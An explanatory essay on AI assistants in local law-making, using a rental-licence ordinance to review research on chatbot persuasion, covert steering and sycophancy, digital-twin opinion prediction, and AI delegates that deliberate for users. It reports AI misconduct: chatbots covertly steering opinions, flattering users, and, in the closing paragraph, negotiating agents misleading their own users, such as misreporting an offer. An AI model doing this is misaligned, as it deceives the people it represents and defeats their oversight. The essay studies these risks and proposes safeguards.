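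In a study published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues paired 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Smithsonian Magazine reports average shifts of around ten points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. The effect also reached double digits in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where people presumably had weaker prior opinions. Few residents will have firm views on rental licences either. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to stick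 to facts.

Experiments have produced different results on why chatbots persuade. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the *Science* experiments, tailoring also added little, but conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Those experiments had a far larger sample, so their estimate for conversation is probably more reliable.

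Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI chatbots with 56 elite competitive debaters, whom they paid to research their topics and offered bonuses for success. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as coached debaters.

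Chatbots can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive chat raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A city that counts petitions or comments could therefore see a surge of support for licences even if residents' opinions had not changed.

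These experiments all put people into a political conversation. In an eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, one group of the 3,160 participants instead used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group's opinions by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, and those who did usually got only a passing mention.

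This result is good news about everyday chatbots, but less so about an assistant for law-making. That assistant's job would be to ask about rentals, so nobody would have to steer the conversation towards them. In a smaller experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some participants. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later. So a slanted assistant might have perhaps half the effect of an openly persuasive one, without the user knowing that anyone was trying to persuade her.

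### Slant and flattery

An assistant can push people in one direction even if nobody intends it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises research in which most larger language models lean slightly to the left on average. Yet Gemini recommended a far-right party too often. A single left-right score therefore can't show how a model will treat a rental ordinance, so the city would need to test the model on that ordinance.

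Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means agreeing with whatever the user says. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* attributes it partly to training that rewards models for being helpful and engaging, which tends to make them validate what users already believe. Flattery harms elicitation differently from slant. A flattering assistant would have praised Viktor's ban, written it up well and never mentioned spare rooms. He would have approved the summary, and checking it against his words would have revealed no problem.

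To tell the two faults apart, the city can invent two residents, one who wants a ban and one who wants no limit, and have each ask the assistant about the draft. If both hear mainly the case for a limit, the assistant is slanted. If each hears mainly the case for their own side, it is flattering them. Both should get much the same facts, including the ones they won't like.

### Telling informing from steering

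A change of mind does not prove that the assistant manipulated someone. If Ines learns that most rentals in the city are spare rooms and raises her limit to 90 nights, the assistant has done its job. The information it gives her must be accurate, but accuracy is not enough, because a list of true facts that all favour one side can also mislead her.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging the process by comparing it with one that people already consider fair, the deliberative poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens receives balanced materials, questions competing experts and discusses the issue in small groups. The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with six language models about 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls. The models had no instructions to persuade. Opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls.

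One important difference was that the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while the chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which other citizens are less likely to do, but they did not test this. We also can't tell from similar average shifts whether the models moved people by giving them good reasons. A new local issue has no earlier poll to compare with, but the rental city could run a small one by inviting 50 randomly chosen residents to discuss the draft for a day. If assistants moved people towards 90 nights while the discussion moved them towards 60, someone should read the conversations to find out why.

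### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard against AI persuasion is to warn people about it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy, the warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which way the model would argue had no clear additional benefit. However, a warning may also make people discount good information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested a chatbot that argued for economists' consensus against common misconceptions, so the people it failed to persuade were worse off.

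Opposing arguments help people test their views, but also persuade them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people who talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them changed their opinions more than those who talked to other kinds. An assistant that only argued against its user would also steer her. It should give Ines the best case for and against each option at similar length, and vary which comes first.

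Using several providers protects against one company's hidden instructions, but less so against faults that the models share. The six models in *DeliberationBench* came from six developers, yet their effects on opinion were nearly indistinguishable. Outside audits are also useful. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can regularly send it the same questions and look for changes in its answers.

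Shorter answers might help as well. The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it was limited to about 50 words at a time, which suggests that an assistant should ask short questions and make few claims, each with a link to its source. The benefit would probably be limited, because the debaters themselves were quite persuasive.

The assistant can also record Ines's view before it explains anything, again afterwards, and a third time a few weeks later. If steering fades as it did in the British experiments, a 10-point push would shrink to about 4 points after a month. But how long a change lasts doesn't prove whether she was steered, because the effect of steering could last and she could forget a good argument. When her answers differ, the assistant should show her all of them, along with what she read in between, and ask which one she wants the council to have.

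## Predicting a person's answer to a question they have not been asked

On the evening of the vote, a councillor proposes an amendment requiring licensed hosts to give their neighbours a phone number that someone answers at night. Ines is at work, and her assistant has never asked her about this. It can either leave her view blank or guess it.

Digital twins are meant to predict how a person would answer a question they have not been asked. Gudiño-Rosero argues that an agent must represent a citizen accurately enough before it can extend her participation. Ines therefore needs a prediction that reflects her own views, while the council may need only an accurate total.

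### Building a twin

Developers start with a language model and some information about the person. The simplest approach uses only demographics, such as "a 34-year-old tenant who works evenings and leans left". Others use richer information, such as survey answers, votes on earlier proposals or an interview transcript. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The average transcript was almost 6,500 words long.

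The developer can then prompt the model, which means giving it this information and an instruction to answer as the person would. If the record is long, software can select the earlier answers most relevant to the new question. The developer can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its predictions better match people's actual answers. Prompting needs data only about Ines, but fine-tuning works best with many other people's answers to the same question, and the city has none for an amendment proposed that evening.

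### What makes a twin a good representative

The obvious test of a twin is whether it says what the person would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging it by the decision that results. Let ω be the outcome of a group's decision and *g*ᵢ(ω) the payoff to participant *i*, meaning how much that outcome is worth to her. Twins represent the group well if, for every participant,

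E[*g*ᵢ(ω) | twins take part] = E[*g*ᵢ(ω) | people take part]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and the equation should hold for every decision procedure the twins may face. In practice the two sides will differ, and the largest difference measures how badly the twins represent people.

Requiring a prediction to match a person's exact words is too strict a test, because many differences in wording have no effect. Ines loses nothing if she would write "60 nights is plenty" and her twin writes "I would support a cap of 60 nights", as long as the procedure responds to both in the same way.

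Checking whether a twin copies a person's replies is also too weak a test, unless the copy must be perfect. A twin could match nearly everything Viktor would say but omit his condition that neighbours have a number to call. A test that scores each reply separately would show one small error. But the next draft would then leave out the phone number, the other residents would respond to that draft, and the final text could end up far from what Viktor would have accepted.

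Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, a mediator drafted a group statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two language models to write the criticisms and tested them on people whose data they had not used in training. The models saw each person's opinion on the question and what that person had written about other questions. Replacing one or all of a group's criticisms with those of the fine-tuned models reduced the estimated payoffs little or not at all. Using criticisms from models that had not been fine-tuned reduced them significantly.

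This result is promising, but the task was limited. The twins already had each person's opinion on the question, so they only had to predict that person's reaction to a draft. Another model estimated the payoffs, and nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues intend their twins to simulate decisions and do not advocate replacing accountable people with them.

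Judging twins by outcomes can also hide a bad one. The mediator in this experiment tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so replacing one person's criticism made little difference even when the replacement was poor. Similarly, in a vote among 1,000 residents, a twin that always voted against Ines's wishes would almost never change the result, so it would hardly affect her expected payoff. A test of outcomes therefore has to be paired with a test of how faithfully each twin represents its person.

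### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict which policy proposals people prefer. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website called Brazucracia saw two proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education, location and political leaning.

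The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70.4%. Random guessing would get half right. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are outdated.

Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always choose proposals from the candidate on their own side. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose Lula's proposals, for example, every model was right at least 80% of the time, against 71% for the rule. In the three comparisons where the rule did better, left-wing participants had chosen a proposal of Bolsonaro's, which suggests that some models also relied heavily on party lines. But the models still got 65% to 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate and the bundle rule could not predict a choice, so they had evidently learned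 something beyond party loyalty.

The models had learned about groups. Two people with the same description would get the same prediction, so a twin of this kind could show the council what left-leaning tenants of Ines's age tend to want, but not how she differs from them. All six models also predicted choices better for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and better for graduates than for people without a degree, even after the researchers balanced the numbers in each group. Some models changed their answer in more than 30% of cases when the two proposals swapped places.

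The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Gudiño and colleagues scored each proposal by its win rate, the share of its pairings it won. The win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding the models' predictions for other participants raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers concluded that language models were not ready for real augmented democracy systems.

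### Better models and richer data

The latest version of the study by Park and colleagues uses a far more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to predict the participants' answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour. The researchers excluded questions that closely repeated something in the interview or the other survey answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Matches with the person's answer |
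|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, even with a very capable model. What people had said about themselves helped much more. Most of this benefit remained with much less than the full two-hour interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy with the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The last row of the table matters because people change their answers, so a twin that disagrees with Ines on Monday may agree with her two weeks later.

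The fine-tuned twin used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Its 75.2% result is therefore a fair guide to how well it would predict answers to a recurring survey, but a less reliable one for a new amendment.

Other recent tests have found much smaller gains. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built twins of people in a long-running Dutch household survey panel. They used answers given before 2023 to predict the same people's later answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers with no information about the person, 51% with background details, and 53% with a profile and relevant past answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 54%.

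*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested AI twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic choices and background. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing news, 1,784 people and their twins answered the same questions. The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 when the person says 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

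The twins scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics, 0.734 for the model with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographics therefore improved the score by almost nothing. The added answers helped more with telling people apart, raising the correlation between twins and people from 0.145 to 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was lower on political questions.

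These twins ran on GPT-4.1, but newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' real answers to each question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the 500 answers contained limited information about the new questions, which would limit even a better language model.

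The results of Park and Peng differ partly because they measured accuracy differently and partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park's interviews covered politics, family and work. In them, participants stated the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng's participants faced new situations that were less related to their earlier answers. Even in Park's study, interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how people played games for real money. A twin given Ines's complaints about rents can probably predict her view of licences, but it has much less information for predicting her view of a night-time phone number.

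### Too average and too consistent

Peng and colleagues found five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers stayed too close to the model's defaults, and varied less than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They resembled demographic stereotypes more than the individual people. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They leaned in particular directions, such as showing more trust in technology than the participants did. Finally, they were too rational and well informed, and showed perfect knowledge on questions that people got wrong.

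Several of these would affect the rental vote. The twins' answers were more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges than those of the people they modelled. If they leaned the same way on rentals, they would overstate support for licences, and using more twins would not correct this. Because the twins' answers also vary less than people's, twins of residents who want a ban or no limit would give answers closer to the middle, and the city would look more moderate to the council than it really is. This reduced variety also fits the finding in *Habermolt* that AI delegates sound alike.

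Twins also exaggerate how consistently people follow an ideology. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models demographic profiles of real Americans, including their party and ideology. The models' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of the real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, was the most extreme. If the party that favours rental licences also wants to close the centre to cars, a twin might well infer that Ines does too, although she drives home from a late shift and hates the idea.

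Making the models answer more randomly weakens these correlations, but it also makes each twin contradict itself. Bang and colleagues found that, with one model, such remedies cut the consistency of repeated answers to 33–59% of the human level. They instead gave each simulated person a fixed set of departures from the party line. This produced a more realistic population, but the method assigns the departures at random, so it can't reveal that Ines departs from her party's line on cars.

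Giving an AI model a person's own words can reduce how much it exaggerates the link between her attitudes and her ideology. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 for AI twins built from demographics and 0.38 for twins built from interviews and survey answers, which removed about 60% of the exaggeration.

### How small errors can reverse a majority

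Suppose 520 of the city's 1,000 residents support requiring a licence and 480 oppose it. If the twins are right 77% of the time for both sides, predicted support is

520 × 0.77 + 480 × 0.23 ≈ 511

The first term counts supporters whom the twins get right, and the second counts opponents whom they mistake for supporters. The majority survives, although the twins misstate the views of 230 people. Now suppose the twins are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents:

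520 × 0.70 + 480 × 0.20 = 460

The twins' predictions now show a majority against licences, but their overall accuracy has fallen only from 77% to about 75%. A city that checked only average accuracy would therefore see nothing alarming.

Such unequal accuracy is plausible, because if the supporters are mostly tenants on low incomes without degrees, they belong to groups whose answers the twins of Gudiño and Peng predicted less well. Richer data should help. Park and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points when predictions used demographics to 2.7 when they used interviews and survey answers. Groups differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeated their own earlier answers.

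The city could also correct the twins by asking a random sample of residents. If real support in the sample is six points higher than the twins predicted for the same people, the city adds six points to the twins' 46% and gets the true 52%. But a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 6.2 points. Even if the city combines the sample and the predictions optimally, twins with this accuracy reduce the margin only to about 5.4 points, which is still too wide to show which side has the majority in a 52–48 split.

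Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why the benefit is so small. Real answers can correct the twins' average error, but they can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack. Shuffling all the twins' answers among the residents would leave the total unchanged, even though each answer would no longer have anything to do with the person it stood for. In their tests, twins could reproduce average results while revealing little about who differed from the average.

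Peng and colleagues estimated that, for a typical question, the twins' average was about as close to the truth as the average of ten real people. This helps explain why predictions improved the Brazilian estimates a lot when the sample was 13 people but much less when it was larger. A city that can get 200 residents to answer a question gains little from simulating the rest.

### When to ask instead of guess

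A twin that is wrong a quarter of the time should ask its user even about library opening hours, because its error rate is above the 1 in 6 threshold for asking about them. It saves her work only if it can identify the questions on which it is much more accurate than its average.

Jia and colleagues found that twins did best where most people gave the same answer, where there were few options, and for people whose answers followed common patterns. They did worst on subjective questions that divided people, and for people with unusual views. This is a problem for law-making, because a council has little need to predict opinion when nearly everyone agrees. The licence question has only two options, but it splits the city almost in half.

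A twin can also use its own confidence to decide which questions to answer. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build twins for 88 people who answer online surveys for pay. A twin filled in an answer only when the model gave it a probability above 75%, and left the other questions to the person. The twins answered 51% of the questions. On a seven-point scale, these answers were off by 0.97 points on average, while the unused guesses for the other questions were off by about 1.5. The model's confidence therefore helped identify its more accurate answers, but a one-point error can still turn mild support into indifference. In the study, 5.7% of participants fully trusted their twin, and a quarter did not trust it at all.

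Other checks need no access to the model's probabilities. The assistant can ask the twin the question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and go to Ines herself if the answer changes. It can also compare the twin's answer with that of a second twin that knows only her demographics. If the two agree and the first can't cite anything she has said on the subject, the answer is a guess about people like her. If they disagree, the difference comes from her own record, and the assistant should show her the passage the first twin relied on so that she can say whether it was interpreted correctly. Regular audits of twins in use can show whether these checks work equally well for tenants and owners.

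The assistant should send Ines one short question about the phone number amendment during her shift. If she doesn't reply in time, the assistant can give the council its guess, labeled as a guess, and the clerk can count predicted views separately from stated ones. If the amendment has a majority only with the predictions included, the council should postpone the vote until more residents have answered.

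## Letting assistants deliberate while their users are absent

The phone number amendment needed one answer from Ines. A debate over the whole ordinance would need much more, because when people deliberate, they exchange reasons before deciding and may change their minds. Her delegate would have to explain her reasons, respond to other people's, and help the group settle on a text she hasn't seen. Two research teams have tried this with real users, one on a public website and the other in an experiment.

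### How Habermolt works

When the researchers wrote up *Habermolt*, the website where delegates debate for their users had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions.

Suppose the rental city used it. Ines chats with her delegate, which asks short questions and saves what it learns about her in a single plain-text memory that it uses for every topic. The delegate looks through the open deliberations at intervals she chooses and joins those where it judges that the memory is sufficient. It finds one on rentals and writes an opinion of two to four sentences in her name. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her about that topic.

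Each delegate can read all the opinions, but the delegates don't talk to one another directly. If an important position seems to be missing, a delegate can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. Each delegate then ranks all the proposed statements. The platform combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and has a rule for resolving cycles, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The winning statement becomes the group's position for the time being.

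When someone's delegate proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their delegates read it. This lets a debate run for months without a closing date. A city would have to stop accepting statements some time before a vote, or the count would include rankings of statements that most delegates had not read.

Ines can edit her memory, opinion or ranking at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. Once a week it emails her about the action by her delegate that an AI judge picks as most likely to have misrepresented her. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, instead has people write their own opinions and criticisms, so it can include only those with time to write.

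### Opinions that come out alike

To measure how varied the opinions were, the researchers converted each one into numbers that represent its meaning and compared it with the others in the same deliberation. Delegates working from memory alone wrote 766 opinions with an average similarity of 0.745. The 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, with an average of 0.649. But 33 is a small sample, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

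In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those delegates had a memory that the researchers counted as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Delegates with longer memories produced opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Delegates that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747.

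The most likely explanation is that a model with nothing relevant in its memory writes roughly what it would write for anyone. If so, a debate on rentals among a thousand delegates could consist mostly of one model's default answers. But similarity is only indirect evidence, because neighbours often do agree. Measuring how faithfully the delegates represent their users would require asking the users whether the opinions were theirs.

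### Agreement on vague statements

The researchers also tested how useful the winning statements were. For ten deliberations, they produced a group statement in ten different ways and had two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, score the results. The judges rated how concrete each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. They also used each delegate's memory and opinion, without asking the users themselves, to decide whether the statement represented that delegate's user better than a standard one written by a single model.

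The statements that had won the delegates' own rankings scored highest for representing people, but only 2.2 and 1.5 for concreteness. The researchers then asked one model to read all the opinions and write the most specific position the majority supported. Its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9 for concreteness but represented people less well, since every detail gives someone a reason to object. In the rental city, a statement of the first kind might be "the city should balance homes and tourism", and one of the second kind might be "owners need a licence for each home and may let it for 60 nights a year".

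The results for specific statements depended on the judge. With the GPT judge, the specific statements beat the standard ones in 26% of comparisons, compared with 62% for the delegates' winners. With the Claude judge, the figures were 87% and 93%. If the Claude judge is right, a city would lose very little by insisting on a specific text. The city could test this by showing residents both kinds of statement.

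### Which delegates get their way

Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 open-ended discussions in which groups of five delegates drafted rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents. The delegates represented simulated users with AI-written life stories. Every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the delegates already agreed. The simulated users gave the policy from their own delegate's group 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, but they also gave 3.97 to a policy from a group without their delegate. As on Habermolt, general statements were easy to agree on.

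The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict. Five delegates discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities, and another AI model redrafted the budget after each round. A delegate had influence if the final budget was close to what its user wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |*p* − *g*|

Here *p* is the percentage the user wanted for a priority, *g* is the percentage in the group's final budget, and the sum runs over the four priorities. If Ines wants to split the money for enforcing the rental rules 50–20–20–10 and the group settles on 30–30–20–20, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

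Across 5,947 simulated discussions, delegates had more influence when their users told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the user's preferred percentages. Speaking later also helped. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Telling a delegate to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Exaggerating the user's numbers worked less well than stating them accurately.

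A second set of 6,000 discussions used only Google's Gemini models and showed the same general pattern. The table gives the size of each effect in that set.

| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One point less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| Stating the user's percentages | 2.45 |
| Speaking fifth in each round rather than first | 1.75 |
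| Using the most influential Gemini model rather than the least | 1.28 |

These effects look small, but so does the benefit of having a delegate at all. On average, the final budgets scored 75.0 for similarity to the preferences of users who had a delegate in the discussion and 68.8 for users who did not. If the effects are additive, a brief, agreeable delegate that speaks first and gives no numbers would leave its user at about 69, hardly better than having no delegate. A wordy, stubborn one that speaks last and gives numbers would leave its user at about 80.

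All of this influence was on an AI model that wrote the budget, and a human drafter might lose patience with long messages. There is still good reason to expect people to exploit such advantages. In a later study with real participants, those with less cooperative delegates liked being represented more, compared with taking part themselves, than other participants did. Users may therefore choose pushy delegates even if they don't know how this affects the outcome.

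Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found no such advantage for pushiness. For a week, AI models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who could not step in once trading began. Telling a model to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. However, the stronger of two Claude models sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees rated both models' deals as equally fair.

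The difference over aggressive instructions may come from the task, since haggling over a snowboard is unlike drafting a budget, or just from the smaller sample. The employees' failure to notice the weaker model is more worrying for the rental city. If the owner of six flats pays for a better delegate, Ines probably won't complain, because she can't see what a better one would have got her.

### How people rated being represented

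In the study with real participants, 746 Americans went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI policy topic. In one, they joined a budget discussion themselves. In another, a delegate interviewed them briefly and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for delegates and 6.1 for the single AI.

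Anthis and colleagues report that delegates recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The calculation is

share recovered = (delegates − single AI) ÷ (direct discussion − single AI)

The ratings out of 10 give a share of (6.9 − 6.1) ÷ (7.6 − 6.1), or about 53%. The 68% appears to come from a longer satisfaction questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, where delegates scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. Ratings that participants gave during each process give a share of 40%, so 68% is the most favourable of the three estimates. The fairness figure is firmer, because delegates and direct discussion did not differ significantly on fairness.

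In the "direct discussion", each participant talked with four AI agents playing members of the public, not with other people. When the researchers asked participants to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly, but nobody in the study had tried the human version. The users also weren't really absent while their delegates spoke. They rated the process after each round, and some commented on how their delegate had performed, including one who felt that it had been "steamrolled".

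People's ratings of how accurately their delegates represented them explained almost none of the satisfaction gap, so a more faithful delegate might not close it. Some people may want to speak for themselves. The study also did not test whether delegates reached the outcome their users would have reached, which is the formal standard for a good representative.

### What to store

Habermolt keeps its memory of each user as one block of text. Ines could correct a sentence in it, but she could not see which of her delegate's opinions that sentence had shaped. Her correction would improve future opinions, but she would have to find and fix the old ones herself, which would take longer the more her delegate had done for her.

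The study recommends splitting the memory into separate entries and linking each to the contributions it affected. Part of Ines's record might look like this.

| What she said | When | How much she cares | Where her delegate used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyone letting a flat should need a licence." | 3 March | A great deal | Opinion and ranking on rentals |
| "Sixty nights sounds about right." | 3 March | Not much | Opinion on rentals |
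| "I drive home after midnight, so keep the centre open to cars." | 10 January | A great deal | Opinion on traffic |

If she changes her mind about the 60 nights, the software can find the opinion on rentals and offer to rewrite it. Keeping her own words also protects against a delegate that makes her sound more certain than she is. When Habermolt's users corrected their delegates, they often softened absolute claims. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a second position that the delegate had left out, or asked for simpler language.

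Habermolt's instructions may cause some of these errors. To prevent bland summaries of both sides, they require the model to state a clear position and forbid phrases such as "however" and "on the other hand". But Viktor's actual view is qualified, and a delegate following those instructions could easily turn it back into "ban them".

### When to require a fresh interview

Evidence from bargaining suggests that a short conversation with the user beforehand helps an agent a lot. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, with another model playing the user. An agent that could talk to its user throughout won 13.7% more on average than one that worked alone from a full written description of what the user wanted. When the user gave real answers only at the start, the gain was 7.0%, or about half. There was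 no gain when the user was present but offered nothing useful.

A city could require an interview whenever a delegate's memory has nothing on the subject or the relevant entry is more than a year old. It should also require one when the user has marked the subject as important. If Ines has no time for an interview, the delegate should stay out of the debate or say that it has no instructions. Habermolt already tells its models to say when the memory gives no clear signal, but those 36 matching openings suggest that they often write something anyway.

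New options that come up during a debate are harder to plan for. If another delegate proposes allowing 120 nights for people who let their own home and 30 for everyone else, an interview from the week before won't cover it. Ines's delegate can ask her one question and leave the option unranked until she answers. Habermolt instead places a new option in the middle of the user's ranking, which would count Ines as having a view before she has given one.

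### Limiting how delegates speak

Anthis and colleagues allowed each delegate one message per round, but wordier delegates still had more influence. The city would therefore need to limit the length of messages as well as their number. It could also have every delegate state its user's preferred numbers in the same format, since leaving them out was a disadvantage, and set the same level of cooperativeness for all delegates. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a budget of turns to use at any time, but they have not tested this. Such a budget would probably favour models that are good at judging when to speak.

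Evidence is mixed on whether speaking order affects how well AI summaries represent people. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), every model except GPT-5 treated speakers differently depending on when they spoke. Claude models represented early speakers more accurately, while two other models favoured speakers at the end. Summarising the debate in small pieces and then combining the summaries reduced the bias. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent effect of position when two models summarised up to 1,000 separate comments.

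The difference may arise because separate comments don't respond to each other, whereas a late speaker in a debate can answer everyone before her. Randomizing the speaking order each round would spread that advantage among the speakers. The city could also have the drafting model work from the same messages in several orders and check whether the drafts agree.

Equal length limits can also be unfair. "No limit on nights" takes four words, but Viktor's position needs several sentences. The city could keep debate messages short and let each delegate attach a longer explanation, which the drafter must check before writing a clause on that point.

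A single debate would also be too long for anyone to follow. If 1,000 delegates each sent three 50-word messages, the transcript would run to 150,000 words, about the length of two novels. Anthis and colleagues propose small committees that revise one another's proposals. With five delegates in each, there would be 200 committees, and each resident could read her own delegate's discussion in a few minutes. But an unusual idea could be dropped in any later round of merging.

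### Bringing users back to check

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but many may never have looked at what their delegate submitted, so a city can't treat a lack of revisions as approval.

The city could instead pay a random 100 of the 1,000 residents to check what their delegates said. If 20 found a serious error, the city could estimate that delegates had misrepresented between about 120 and 280 residents. The council could use that estimate to decide how far to trust the debate, but the check would correct only the errors in the sample.

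For everyone else, checking has to be very easy. A message to Ines could quote two sentences her delegate wrote and offer three buttons: "That's right", "That's not what I think" and "I've changed my mind". Habermolt cannot currently distinguish an error from a change of mind. They call for different responses because only an error means that earlier opinions may also be wrong.

The message should quote the delegate's words, because the delegate's own account may be unreliable. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games where a user was present. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Such conduct did not improve the results, so a city that checked only outcomes would miss it.

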